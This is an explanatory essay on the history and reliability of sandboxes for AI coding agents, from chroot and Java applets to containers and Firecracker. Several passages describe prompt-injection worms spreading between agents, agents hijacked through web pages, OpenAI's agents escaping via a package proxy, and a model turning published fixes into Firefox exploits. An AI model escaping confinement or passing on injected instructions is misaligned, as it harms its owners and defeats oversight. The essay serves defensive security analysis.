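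OpenAI's alignment researchers have shown that models will pass on prompt injections of this kind, but when Green wrote at the end of September, nobody had seen one spreading in the wild. Lemmer-Webber (2026) had predicted in March that a worm would appear soon, in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*. Almost seven months without a known case doesn't refute the forecast, but it suggests that a working worm needs more than models that pass on injections. It would have to hijack agents from different makers, with different instructions and permissions, often enough to keep spreading.

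People already connect agents in the way that worries Green. *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026) shows how to run three agents in separate gVisor sandboxes and connect them through a chat server in a fourth. Each agent is well separated from the host's kernel but can, by design, still send text to the other two. If one agent persuades another to do something harmful that the second agent's permissions allow, a vendor could still truthfully report that no agent escaped its sandbox.

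How much this matters depends on who else can write to the services an agent reads. A developer who runs one agent on one project faces little risk from a worm, although a stranger's web page could still hijack that agent. A company whose agents all read the same mailboxes and documents is much more exposed, and giving each agent its own microVM wouldn't change that.

### What a useful sandbox has to leave open

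There is a good argument that sandboxes are not futile. Dinaburg observes that a virtual machine is useful only if its owner can see its screen and move files in and out, and the agent almost always needs some network access too. A sandbox without these channels would confine nearly anything but have little use.

Even a flawless isolation mechanism would let a harmful email through if the owner's policy allowed the agent to send email. Rules on destinations or file types wouldn't help much, because the harm lies in how another agent responds to the text. So part of what Green describes is a limit on what policy can do, and no improvement in the mechanism, such as moving from containers to virtual machines, can remove it.

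The owner can still restrict the channels. Willison describes a design in which the agent stays outside the sandbox and only the code it runs goes inside. A proxy lets that code contact approved hosts and adds any credentials to its outgoing requests, so the code can use a service without holding the password. The code could still misuse the service while connected, so the owner also has to limit what the account can do. For example, an agent that only needs to read a shared document shouldn't have an account that can edit it.

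The reply works better against Green than against Dinaburg, whose virtual machine failed because of flaws in code. Policy and mechanism are also less separate than the reply implies, since every open channel needs software to run it. One escape from Dinaburg's machine used a networking library he hadn't known was there. Allowing network access was a reasonable policy, but it enlarged the attack surface.

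### The case that scrutiny strengthens sandboxes

Mozilla draws almost the opposite lesson from capable models. Its Firefox browser runs each website in a separate sandbox, so attackers try to combine a flaw in the code that displays pages with another in the sandbox. Mozilla published *The zero-days are numbered* in April 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model found 271 flaws in Firefox.

Its argument starts with the cost of attacks. Browser makers never expected to remove every flaw, so they tried to make attacks so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford them, and even they would hesitate to waste a good one. Attackers still had an advantage because they needed only one flaw, while defenders had to protect everything. Automated testing tools found many flaws but covered some parts of the code poorly. Finding the rest required a skilled person to read the source, and an attacker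 could spend months doing this for a single flaw.

Mozilla reports that models can now do this reading as well as the best people. When finding a flaw becomes easy for everyone, a secret flaw loses much of its value, since defenders will probably find it too. Mozilla also says the models have found nothing that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. It concludes that Firefox's flaws are finite and that defenders can eventually find them all, because people designed the browser in modules they could reason about. In a footnote, Mozilla warns that if AI tools write more and more of the code, it may become too complicated for people to understand, and new flaws may appear as fast as the old ones disappear.

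Linux matters more than Firefox to shared-kernel sandboxes, and its developers are more cautiously hopeful. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who handles reports on the kernel's security list. Tarreau says that AI tools mainly added worthless reports for a year, but that most reports are now correct and different people have begun to report the same flaws. These duplicates are mildly encouraging, because if separate searches keep finding the same flaws, maintainers who fix them also remove many of the flaws that an attacker's tools would find. However, an attacker may have found them already. According to Slashdot, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, warned people who find a bug with AI that somebody else has probably found it too, and wanted them to send a fix with the report.

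In an interview that skybrian quotes, Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel developer, said, "For the kernel, we can handle it." He was more worried about smaller projects, which have fewer people to deal with a flood of reports. By November, Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) relayed a suggestion that the worst might be over for the kernel.

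This work takes a lot of effort even for large teams. *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that security fixes take up 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier. Mozilla also had free access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. AI can write some of the fixes, and *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI supplied suggested fixes with the 81 flaws its model found. But somebody has to check them. When Kroah-Hartman asked a model for kernel problems and their fixes, it produced 60, and about a third were wrong.

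Scrutiny strengthens a mechanism only if someone competent is there to repair it. Tarreau expects that developers who release software and then disappear will have to start maintaining it properly, according to LWN's *Significant raise of kernel security vulnerability reports*. An agent sandbox may combine the kernel, which has thousands of contributors, with small libraries and a vendor's own proxy, which have fewer. Outsiders also need something to examine, and Willison complains that sandbox makers rarely document their work thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust the sandboxes.

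Mozilla's optimism is also about flaws in code. A kernel fix reaches everyone who installs it, but correcting one user's careless policy doesn't stop the next user from making the same mistake. Trust handoffs fall somewhere in between, because a vendor can fix one for all its customers and then create another by connecting the agent to a new tool.

### Fixes that nobody has installed yet

Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders if they can write fixes and get them to users quickly. He wrote this in late April, about four months before he endorsed Dinaburg. The two judgments are compatible, because two of the three escapes from Dinaburg's machine relied on flaws that other people had already disclosed. The software may have been getting safer even though Dinaburg's copy was out of date.

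A fix can even help attackers for a while. Firefox and Linux are open source, so anyone can read a fix as soon as the developers publish it and work out what flaw it corrects. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this for the research group Epoch AI in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. They gave GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. It produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after more than $100,000 of preparatory research, and the fastest took 12 hours.

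Firefox's other protections still blocked the attack in the newest versions, so the model also needed a separate, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported that flaw, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder. The same model failed against Google's Chrome at a similar total cost. But each successful attack took less than two days, while both browsers now ship updates weekly. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them from test versions to users faster.

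Vendors have started to release updates faster. Firefox moved to a faster schedule in September (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026). That month Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, also moved to a two-week cycle for stable updates (Slashdot, *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs*, 2026). Mozilla's experience is too optimistic a guide to what shared-kernel sandboxes can expect, because a browser can update itself overnight while a kernel update has to wait for a restart.

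Niels Provos (2026), in *The day after the zero-days*, thinks defenders can't win by patching faster. Anyone can buy more searching for flaws, but the organisations that have to install the fixes can't speed up in the same way. Code that Provos added to the OpenBSD operating system in 1998 contained a flaw that could crash the kernel. The flaw remained for 27 years, despite unusually careful reviewers, until Mythos found it in April 2026. Provos then found it again with cheaper models, including one that anybody can download, and concludes that defenders should assume attackers have the same tools.

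He would rather build limits that hold whichever flaw an attacker finds. He favours hardware keys for logging in, a ban on all outgoing connections except approved ones, and a list of the only programs a machine may run. In his analysis of public breach reports, these three controls would have impeded about 65% of the incidents. They suit coding agents less well than ordinary servers. An agent that writes new programs can't work if it may run only those already on a list, and hardware keys protect people's accounts more than they confine a process. The network rule works for agents too, but it depends on the software behind the approved route being secure. OpenAI's agents got out through a package proxy, the only connection they were allowed.

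### Four questions that divide the views

Nearly everyone in this dispute recommends several layers of protection, few credentials and fast updates. They disagree about which one engineers should work on next, and their choice depends on how they answer four questions.

1. What happened to earlier mechanisms? Supporters of separate kernels expect shared-kernel sandboxes to go the way of older mechanisms that vendors gave up as security boundaries. People who would keep them, and those who put their faith in scrutiny, need examples of mechanisms that came under heavy attack and grew stronger. If both kinds exist, the useful task is to find out what distinguished them.

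2. Where do agent sandboxes fail? The dispute over separate kernels depends on whether agents get out mostly through the kernel or through loose policies and trust handoffs. Green's worry is about harm that spreads while every sandbox works as intended, and the remedy for that is to limit what agents can do through the services they share.

3. Do the flaws run out? Mozilla's case requires developers to remove flaws faster than new code adds them, and users to install the fixes before attackers exploit what they reveal. Dinaburg's advice makes sense if either condition fails. Provos would build the same limits anyway, because he doesn't want safety to depend on the answer.

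4. What can the evidence establish? One escape proves that a particular sandbox failed under particular conditions. A long period without escapes proves less, since attackers may have had easier targets. Counts of known flaws are ambiguous too, and Braun and Kerschbaumer caution against using them as a measure of security because vendors don't have to list the flaws they find themselves. Someone who trusts scrutiny will give weight to years of attack and repair. Someone who regards the agent as an intruder will reply that those years came before the next model.

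## Earlier mechanisms that were given up as security boundaries

Supporters of separate kernels compare today's agent sandboxes to older mechanisms that engineers once trusted to contain hostile code but no longer do. The best-known examples are the Unix command chroot, Java's sandbox for programs from web pages, and several sandboxes inside Python and JavaScript. The maintainers of all of these eventually advised people to use something else, only partly because of attacks.

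### chroot and FreeBSD's jails

The chroot command makes a program treat a directory the administrator has chosen as the top of the file tree. Paths that start with a slash then begin at that directory instead of the top of the whole system, so the same path may lead to a different file or to none. Klara Systems, a FreeBSD consultancy, dates the command to the seventh edition of Unix, which Bell Labs released in 1979. Jake Edge's LWN article lists its intended uses as installation, debugging and running programs that need old libraries.

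Administrators also used chroot to confine name servers and web servers, which exchange data with strangers. They started each server in a chroot directory that held only the files it needed, so an intruder who took over the server would not see the rest of the disk. FTP servers that let anyone fetch files without an account depended largely on chroot for their security, according to *Jails* (Kamp and Watson, 2000).

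A process running as root, the Unix administrator account, can easily leave a chroot directory, and the manual page describes one way to do it. An ordinary process must first become root to leave, perhaps through a faulty program inside the directory that runs with root's rights. Chroot also changes only the view of files, so a confined process can still observe and interfere with other programs on the machine.

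In September 2007 a developer sent the Linux kernel mailing list a patch to close the documented way out of chroot. Alan Cox, a leading kernel developer, objected in *Chroot bug* (Cox, 2007) that chroot "is not and never has been a security tool." As far as he knew, it came from debugging and testing. The Unix standards specified the behaviour that the patch would change. Root also had so many other ways out that Cox compared the repair to closing one gate in a fence with 10,000 open ones.

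Cox's main opponent, David Newall, replied in the same thread that countless production servers used chroot for security, and that a chroot that didn't change the root was faulty whatever its purpose (Newall, 2007). In a line that Galibert (2007) quotes, he accepted that there were thousands of ways out. But he didn't think chroot itself should be one of them. Cox answered that chroot does change the root but doesn't guarantee that a process can't change it back. According to Slashdot's *When Not to Use chroot*, another developer criticized the administrators, calling "incompetent people implementing security solutions" a real problem. Most kernel developers sided with Cox.

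The two men were thinking of different attackers. Cox was right about a process with root's powers, and the patch might have made administrators more confident without making them any safer. But a server can run without root, and then chroot helps. In *Complexity* (2013), the LWN reader dlang gives the example of a flaw that lets strangers read any file a server can reach. Chroot limits them to the files in the server's chroot directory.

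FreeBSD, another Unix system, had already added a stronger boundary on top of chroot. It was called a jail and was released with FreeBSD 4.0 in 2000. Poul-Henning Kamp, one of FreeBSD's developers, agreed that nobody had designed chroot for security. He and Robert Watson built jails because web-hosting companies wanted to put many customers on one machine and give each of them root's powers over their own part.

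Kamp and Watson blocked the three known kinds of escape from chroot, hid outside processes from those in the jail, and tied each jail to one network address. Limiting root was the most tedious job, because they had to review about 260 places where the kernel checked for root's powers. They let a jailed root through only about 35 of these checks. The kernel refused it at the rest by default, and would do the same at any check added later unless developers made an exception. Kamp and Watson also listed what a jail would not prevent, such as two processes exchanging messages over the network.

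Linux still includes chroot, but its maintainers never made it the security boundary Newall wanted. They had never promised that it was one, so administrators had to change their minds about it. Edge advised readers not to use chroot as any kind of security tool. Container makers use file-tree namespaces instead, though Biederman warned that security wasn't the main point of namespaces either.

### Java's sandbox for code from web pages

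Java's designers promised a security boundary. In the 1990s, a web page could include an applet, a small Java program that the browser downloaded and ran. A component called the Security Manager kept applets away from the user's files and most of the network. The first version of Java had only eight packages of library code, according to *JEP 411* (2021), a proposal from OpenJDK, the project that develops Java. With so little code, the designers could make each sensitive function call the Security Manager before acting.

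At first, Java applets had almost no access, while local programs had full access. As the libraries grew, the designers no longer wanted every local program to reach everything in them. In Java 1.2 they extended the Security Manager to all code, so that an application's owner could grant it only the permissions it needed. Server software also used the sandbox to isolate applications from one another.

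When a program asks for something sensitive, such as a file, Java's Security Manager checks the chain of functions that led to the request and refuses if any of them lacks permission. However, Java's own libraries sometimes need a file that the program isn't allowed to read, such as the time-zone database. A trusted library can therefore have the check stop at itself, so that the functions that called it aren't checked. Some library functions skip the full search and check only the function that called them directly.

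Holzinger, Triller and colleagues (2016), in *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation*, examined how attackers got past these checks. They collected 87 public exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) for flaws catalogued between 2003 and 2013. They tested each exploit in isolation, cut it down to its essential lines, and merged exploits that did the same thing. Of the 61 that remained, 56 bypassed the sandbox completely, three revealed information and two disrupted the system.

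The 61 exploits relied on nine weaknesses. In 32 exploits, the attacker used internal parts of the library that the sandbox was supposed to keep off limits. In 22, the attacker got a trusted library function to make a call for them. This was especially useful with functions that checked only their direct caller, because that caller was now trusted and the request was allowed. The designers had intended this limited check, and it became dangerous only when another part of the library passed on a request from untrusted code.

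More than half of the original 87 exploits came from one research company, so the percentages partly reflect what its staff chose to study. The collection also includes only successful attacks, so it can't be used to estimate how many the sandbox stopped. Still, it shows that attackers had many ways to defeat the sandbox completely and that the same few weaknesses kept returning.

Holzinger and colleagues found that vendors tended to fix a particular flaw but not its cause, so attackers could use a similar flaw instead. An exploit for one version of Java 7 still worked on a later Java 8 after small changes. By then dozens of developers had worked on the Java sandbox, and almost none of its creators were still in charge. Vendors did tighten the sandbox, raising the number of off-limits packages from four in the first release of Java 7 to 47 in a 2016 release of Java 8. According to Fraunhofer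 IEM, a German research institute involved in the study, Java was the main route criminals used to attack computers in 2013 and 2014.

Even so, Java's developers gave mostly other reasons for abandoning the Security Manager. It had lost its original purpose in 2018, when Oracle, which leads Java's development, removed the browser plug-in for applets. When OpenJDK marked the Security Manager for removal in 2021, the developers wrote that few applications had ever used it. It slowed programs down, and most programmers found it too much trouble to work out every permission an application needed. It also couldn't address 19 of the 25 kinds of flaw on a 2020 industry list of the most dangerous ones.

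The Security Manager also took a lot of work to maintain. In *JEP 486*, the 2024 proposal to disable it permanently, Mullan and Buckley counted over 1,000 library methods that had to check permissions and over 1,200 that had to raise their own permissions. The library team had to review every change to these methods, though very few people used the Security Manager. In the team's experience, most of those who did granted every permission.

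Kamp and Watson had described this outcome in 2000, when explaining why they hadn't divided root's powers into many small permissions. They thought such schemes became so complicated that administrators either left "all doors open" or trusted protection that wasn't there. A vendor who designs detailed permissions for a coding agent faces the same risk.

Criminals' attacks on Java gave users and browser makers a good reason to get rid of applets, which may also have helped end the demand for them. But if applets had stayed popular, Java's maintainers would probably have had to keep repairing the sandbox however often it failed.

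A few people still wanted the Security Manager. In Bateman (2024), *New candidate JEP*, a user named Lothar Kimmeringer objected that replacing part of it with features of each operating system would end his application's portability, which was why he had chosen Java twenty years earlier. Alan Bateman, an Oracle developer, suggested a tool that rewrites a program as it loads and intercepts particular calls. Such a tool may stop a plug-in from accidentally shutting down the application, but Mullan and Buckley note that truly malicious code had countless ways around such interception even under the Security Manager.

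Java 24 and later cannot start with the Security Manager enabled. Older versions still have it, and Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* announces that a later release will remove the rest of its API. Mullan and Buckley say they never recommended it for confining whole applications, although the redesign in Java 1.2 had encouraged something close to that. Java's maintainers now recommend containers, hypervisors, seccomp and Apple's App Sandbox because these are widely used and easier to learn. Several of these mechanisms now confine AI agents, but the maintainers don't say how well they would withstand a determined attacker.

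### Sandboxes inside Python

Python's developers also tried to run untrusted code next to trusted code in the same program. They provided two modules, rexec and Bastion, which put the untrusted code in what the Python documentation's *Restricted Execution* calls a "padded cell". Code in the cell got a reduced set of functions, which might include a version of the file-opening function that did not allow writing. Grail, a web browser written in Python, used the modules to run applets.

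Python 2.2 gave programs new ways to inspect their own internals, and its developers didn't block enough of them for restricted code. Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, disabled the `rexec` and `Bastion` modules in January 2003. He warned anyone who used them on source code from anonymous users to stop at once, because the new holes were "big enough to drive an airplane carrier through" (van Rossum, 2003, *Deleting rexec.py and Bastion.py*).

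Later that day, van Rossum (2003) wrote in *new features for 2.3?* that he would still like to have the restricted mode, even if it wasn't perfect, and that the obstacle was mostly a lack of "brain cycles". Nobody did the work, and Python 3 dropped rexec, according to the Python documentation's *rexec*.

New features were less likely to weaken FreeBSD's jails than Python's restricted execution. The FreeBSD kernel denied privileged operations to root inside a jail unless a developer had made an exception, so an operation that developers overlooked usually stayed blocked. Python let restricted code use any new way of inspecting the program unless somebody remembered to forbid it, so the same kind of oversight opened a security hole.

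Victor Stinner, another Python developer, tried again in 2010. A programmer called Tav had written a small Python sandbox and challenged others to break it, which they quickly did. Stinner thought the idea was worth saving, added more protections and released the result as pysandbox. He later told other developers that he had hoped to eventually put it into Python itself. He connected the sandbox to a chat bot on a French Python channel, where people spent most of their time trying to break out of it.

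The first flaw in Stinner's pysandbox appeared after three months, and another appeared just after he had fixed it. More followed seven months later. In late 2013, a public security challenge produced two in less than a day, one of which used Python's error messages to read files. Stinner fixed them but decided that the project was "broken by design" (*The pysandbox project is broken*, 2013). He could block the function that opens files, but unrelated features might still give indirect access to them. All of the interpreter's code was part of the boundary, and two of its main directories alone held more than 126,000 lines of C.

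The repairs had also made the sandbox almost useless. Each one took away an ordinary language feature, including basic ways of deleting an item from a dictionary. Turning off any one protection opened a hole, and Stinner judged that pysandbox could handle little more than simple arithmetic. Companies had asked him about using it on their websites, and he told them and everyone else to put the whole Python process in an external sandbox, such as one that used seccomp.

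Coghlan (2013) agreed with Stinner, writing in the same discussion that he even remotely trusted only operating system sandboxes, such as SELinux and Linux containers. Van Rossum (2013) also agreed. He thanked Stinner for publishing a negative result and said he didn't believe in "portable security" anyway.

Others kept trying. When a new challenge appeared in 2016, Stinner pointed out that even Python's text type is implemented in about 20,000 lines of C (quoted in D'Aprano, 2016, *Challenge*). A sandbox could therefore give a program very few functions and still expose a great deal of code. The pysandbox repository is now read-only and includes advice to run Python in a sandbox, "not the opposite".

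PyPy, an alternative version of Python, has a sandbox that lets untrusted code use the whole language but runs it in a separate process that can't open files or connections. The process has to send each request to an outer program, which decides whether to carry it out. The outer program is much smaller than a language interpreter, so there is less code to check.

### The end and return of vm2

The best-known example in JavaScript is vm2, a library for Node.js, the runtime that runs JavaScript outside the browser. Patrik Simek started it in 2014 to run untrusted code in an application's own process. This is faster than using a separate process and lets the code and the application share data easily. Vm2 gives the untrusted code stand-ins for the application's objects and checks every exchange through them.

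Researchers kept finding exchanges that vm2 failed to check. In 2023 Simek announced that he was ending the project because of an escape so complicated that fixing it seemed impossible. In a copy of his notice on Ecosyste.ms' *vm2*, he also blames the growing complexity of Node.js and says that recent reports had shown the project couldn't continue as it was. The same file describes vm2 as running untrusted code "securely", but that word is crossed out. Simek recommended the isolated-vm library instead.

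The end of vm2 turned out to be temporary. In January 2026 the project released a fix for a critical escape caused by inadequate filtering of certain callback functions, according to heise online's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2*. In May Simek published advisories for thirteen critical flaws and urged users to install version 3.11.2, according to CSO Online's *13 new critical holes in JavaScript sandbox allow execution of arbitrary code* (2026). One of the thirteen, which he had already fixed in an earlier version, worked only on Node.js 25, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026). The safety of vm2 therefore depends partly on Node.js, which its developers don't control.

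Simek now promises much less for vm2. In the current documentation, the developers write that people will probably find new escapes and that nobody should rely on the library alone. They consider it suitable for code from a fairly trusted source if the user adds other layers of protection and installs updates promptly. For code from strangers, they urge users to choose stronger isolation, such as containers, gVisor, Firecracker or isolated-vm, though isolated-vm's own developers now only maintain it.

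By June 2026 the project was releasing updates regularly again. Snyk, a security company that rates software packages, called its maintenance healthy and listed no known security issues, although it had only one maintainer. That rating mostly measures how promptly someone repairs the library. It can't show that the design will prevent further escapes, and a project may score well because it has had so many to fix.

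The advice from vm2's developers also makes the library a poor choice for running code written by an AI agent. A developer may trust the company that made the model, but a successful prompt injection lets an outsider decide what the agent writes, which makes the code more like a stranger's submission than a plug-in from a known author.

### What these mechanisms had in common

The Java, Python and JavaScript sandboxes failed in similar ways. Hostile code shared a language runtime with the code it was supposed to be isolated from, and almost any language feature could become a way to escape. The runtimes were large and kept growing, often through changes by developers who weren't thinking about the sandbox.

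The Linux kernel is even larger and also keeps changing, so shared-kernel sandboxes have some of the same problem. But a program can reach the kernel only through system calls, and a filter can reduce the number available. Stinner had no such small interface to filter in pysandbox, which supports his advice to use seccomp instead. His experience is a stronger warning about agent sandboxes with loose filters than about shared kernels in general. It applies even more directly to products that try to confine an agent's code inside a programming language.

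Chroot failed for a different reason. Users relied on it as a security boundary, but its maintainers had never said it was one, so when users reported an escape, the maintainers told them that nothing was broken. A developer choosing a sandbox today can ask whether each mechanism's maintainers treat an escape as a flaw they will fix. Linux developers do for user namespaces. It is less clear whether Apple does for Seatbelt, since it has deprecated the command that starts it.

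Popularity also mattered, but it didn't decide every case. The Security Manager ended largely because hardly anyone used it, and agents make that unlikely to happen to bubblewrap or Seatbelt. Python's restricted mode ended because nobody had time to repair it, which is a smaller risk for the kernel than for a vendor's own proxy. But Stinner gave up pysandbox while companies were still asking for it, because he had concluded that no repair could make it both safe and useful. If vendors give up shared-kernel sandboxes for agents, they will more likely do so for a reason like his than for lack of demand.

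## Earlier mechanisms that were attacked, repaired and kept

Stinner gave up pysandbox because every repair took away something its users needed. Containers, virtual machines and the memory protection in processors also turned out to have serious flaws after people began using them to keep strangers' programs apart, but they were still useful after repairs. Seccomp, by contrast, was at first so strict that hardly anyone could use it, and it became popular only after a redesign.

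### Containers and user namespaces

Linux containers grew partly out of work on sharing a machine's resources. Randal recounts that in 2006 and 2007 Rohit Seth and Paul Menage worked on a kernel feature that limits and measures how much memory and processor time a group of processes uses. They called it "process containers", and it later became control groups. By then Google was using a system called Borg to pack its own programs onto shared machines, partly to waste less capacity. In 2008 a tool called LXC combined control groups with namespaces, and in 2013 Docker built on LXC to package and move software.

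As Docker spread, some companies used containers for the harder job of separating programs whose owners had no reason to trust each other. Amazon was more careful with Lambda, a service launched in 2014 to run customers' short programs on demand. According to *Firecracker* (2020), a blog's summary of a paper by Amazon's engineers, the first version put different customers in different virtual machines and used containers only between programs of the same customer. Wheeler (2014), in *Cloud Security*, ranked containers below virtual machines and warned that they often need other mechanisms around them. Randal cites a study of Docker flaws from 2014 and 2015, most of which involved the separation of files.

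User namespaces, which Linux developers finished in 2013, caused trouble in the kernel because they let ordinary users reach code once reserved for administrators. Loutfi (2023) points out in *Restricted unprivileged user namespaces are coming to Ubuntu 23.10* that even if user namespaces had no flaws of their own, an attacker could use them to reach a flaw in that code. They also have security benefits, since they can replace many programs that run with real administrator rights.

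The exposed code can be very old. *A Race Within A Race*, by the security company Calif, describes one such flaw and dates it to 2005. The flaw was in the part of Linux that gives programs direct access to network packets, and exploiting it required a special network permission. User namespaces give ordinary users that permission inside the namespace, so an attacker could use the flaw to take over the kernel and escape a container. The kernel's developers fixed it in Linux 6.16, about twenty years later.

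Google learned more about such flaws by paying people to exploit them. In 2020 it extended its rewards programme to the Linux kernel that its customers' containers share, and by June 2023 the payments had reached $1.8 million. Google (2023) reported that 60% of the past year's submissions exploited io_uring. This fairly new part of Linux lets a program give the kernel a queue of file and network requests, which is faster than making a separate system call for each. Every submission that got past Google's experimental defences also used an io_uring flaw.

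Google responded by removing most programs' access to io_uring. According to *Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits, we are limiting io_uring* (Koczka, 2023), Google disabled it in ChromeOS and on its production servers, blocked Android apps from accessing it, and was considering turning it off by default in one of its container services. Google praised the component's speed and its developers' quick fixes, but considered it safe only for trusted programs.

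Google later changed its contest rules, disabling io_uring on the main target and offering an extra $20,000 for exploits that worked without user namespaces. Disabling io_uring protected Google's users from a troublesome component, but researchers still found exploitable flaws elsewhere in the kernel. According to *From zero to emo* (u1f383, 2025), many of the flaws they had exploited since late 2024 were in the code that schedules network traffic.

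Ubuntu's developers had to restrict user namespaces without breaking the programs that need them. Loutfi, who works for Canonical, credits Google with finding that 44% of exploits required user namespaces, although Google's announcement doesn't give that figure. Ubuntu already had a switch that turned user namespaces off for ordinary users, but Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* explains that using the switch broke desktop environments, Flatpak and container tools. In October 2023 Ubuntu introduced a more selective control that uses AppArmor to decide which programs may create user namespaces.

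This also took a lot of work. The developers searched Ubuntu's software archive for programs with a legitimate need, including Firefox and Chrome, and wrote exceptions for them. They couldn't do this for everything people install from elsewhere. The Launchpad bug report *Unprivileged user namespace restrictions break various applications* records failures in programs from inside and outside the archive.

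In 2025 the security firm Qualys reported to Ubuntu three ways around the restriction, some of which used programs that Ubuntu had exempted. Ubuntu did not count these as vulnerabilities, because a user who got past the restriction had only the access that most versions of Linux allow anyway. That is reasonable for an extra layer of protection, but it means that nobody should rely on the restriction alone. Claude Code and Cursor also need exceptions for their own sandboxes, which increases the number of programs that can still create user namespaces.

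A container can fail even when the kernel has no flaw. Docker normally uses a small program called runc to set up and start each container, and so does Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. *Analysis of Security in OS-Level Virtualization* (Ketha, Song and Zhu, 2025) describes a runc flaw from 2024 that let an attacker reach the host's files, and notes that one from 2019 was of the same kind.

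In November 2025, developers disclosed three more flaws in runc. According to CNCF, the foundation that oversees Kubernetes, runc had failed to enforce its limits on writing to special files that control the kernel, so a malicious container could take over the host. The developers fixed all three flaws in new releases, and the makers of two similar programs, crun and youki, began fixing related ones. The danger was greatest where people could run unchecked container images or supply their own instructions for building one. A coding agent that builds images from a stranger's project can expose its owner to the same danger.

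The CNCF recommends user namespaces as a defence against the runc flaws because these namespaces can make a container's administrator an ordinary user on the host. An owner can use this defence and still keep Ubuntu's restriction on user namespaces by letting only the program that sets up the container create one.

Containers are still in use, and flaws still turn up in both runc and the kernel. Similar flaws keep recurring in runc, as they did in Java. But the owner of a container can run it inside a virtual machine, as Amazon did. This keeps the container's packaging without relying on the shared kernel to separate customers.

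### Virtual machines

VMware, founded by the Stanford researchers who had revived virtual machines, released a workstation product in 1999 and two server products in 2001. Businesses used such products to replace several physical servers with one. The virtual machines on that server all belonged to the same business, so a flaw that let one interfere with another did limited harm. In 2006 Amazon began testing EC2, which rented virtual machines to anyone who would pay. Randal cites later researchers who pointed out that strangers sharing a machine need stronger isolation than a single owner does.

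Security researchers were also using virtual machines to study malicious software, since they could run a sample and then discard the machine. Early in 2007, Tavis Ormandy of Google's security team investigated whether this was safe. *On virtualisation* (Ormandy, 2007) reports several ways to break out of a virtual machine. Most were flaws in emulated devices, the software that imitates hardware such as a network card. For example, one piece of graphics code failed to check the limits of the area it was copying, which could let an attacker take control of the program running the virtual machine.

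Ormandy's results surprised people who had thought of a virtual machine as an impenetrable barrier. *Breachable virtual machines?*, a blog post from April 2007, describes a long-held suspicion that escapes were unknown only because nobody had looked for them. SC Media reported that many of the flaws Ormandy had found in QEMU also applied to other products. It also described a separate flaw from that year in a VMware product's shared folders, a feature that users of coding agents still like to have. The flaw was a directory traversal, which let a program name files outside the folder it was supposed to stay in.

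Ormandy worked with the vendors on fixes. He advised owners to turn off devices and features they didn't need, install updates quickly, and treat a virtual machine as a service that an attacker might take over. He suggested running it with few privileges, much as administrators did with their web servers.

Emulated devices remained a weak point. Randal cites a study of flaws in the hypervisors Xen and KVM between 2008 and 2012, in which device emulation was the most common route of attack, accounting for 34% of the flaws in Xen and 40% of those in KVM. In 2015 Jason Geffner found a flaw called VENOM in QEMU, the program that usually imitates hardware for KVM. Geffner reports in *VENOM* that the flaw was in the virtual floppy disk controller and could let a guest run code on the host. QEMU still imitated a floppy drive, though hardly any cloud customer could have needed one by then. QEMU's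 developers fixed the flaw.

In *Poacher Turned Gamekeeper*, Wojtczuk (2014) argued for keeping hypervisors despite these flaws. He had spent eight years breaking them but still thought they were the best available way to isolate malicious software. The main alternative was a sandbox like Chrome's, which depends on the operating system's kernel, and he considered the Windows kernel a vast attack surface. He wanted designers who cared about isolation to expose less of the hypervisor to the guest.

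Amazon did so with Firecracker, which it released in 2018 for speed as well as security. Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) explains that Lambda's customers wanted their programs to start faster and scale up more quickly than traditional virtual machines allowed. In *Firecracker* (2020), Agache, Brooker and colleagues considered the usual choice between slow virtual machines and less secure containers unacceptable for a public cloud. They also rejected sandboxes inside a programming language, because customers needed to run any Linux program unchanged.

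Memory was a large part of the problem. A Lambda program may use only 128 MB, so a server with a terabyte of memory has room for about 8,000. The blog summary of the paper gives QEMU's overhead as 131 MB per virtual machine, so 8,000 of them would need another terabyte for overhead. Firecracker adds about 3 MB per virtual machine, or 24 GB in total. One server can create up to 150 Firecracker virtual machines per second.

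Amazon achieved this mainly by leaving things out, such as USB, displays, speakers and microphones, which programs on a server don't use. QEMU has more than 1.4 million lines of code, while Firecracker has about 50,000, written in the safer language Rust. Unit 42's *Making Containers More Isolated*, a security company's comparison from about 2019, lists four remaining devices: a disk, a network card, a text console and a keyboard whose only button stops the machine. Firecracker also had no way to share folders with the host, so it couldn't have a flaw like the one in VMware's shared folders.

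Each Firecracker process also runs in its own sandbox of seccomp, namespaces and control groups, so an attacker who takes over the process through a faulty device must still escape the sandbox. Ormandy had recommended fewer devices and fewer rights eleven years earlier, but Amazon had a commercial reason to build a whole product that way.

The design has drawbacks. In Amazon's tests, Firecracker managed about 13,000 disk reads a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000. The engineers' slides, *Lightweight Virtualization for Serverless Applications* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), list other problems from daily use. Turning off hyperthreading, a processor feature, revealed two bugs in a networking library and one in Amazon's own code. The engineers concluded that rewriting parts of the operating system would have caused even more trouble. gVisor takes that approach, and Unit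 42 found that it supported only about 70% of Linux's system calls at the time.

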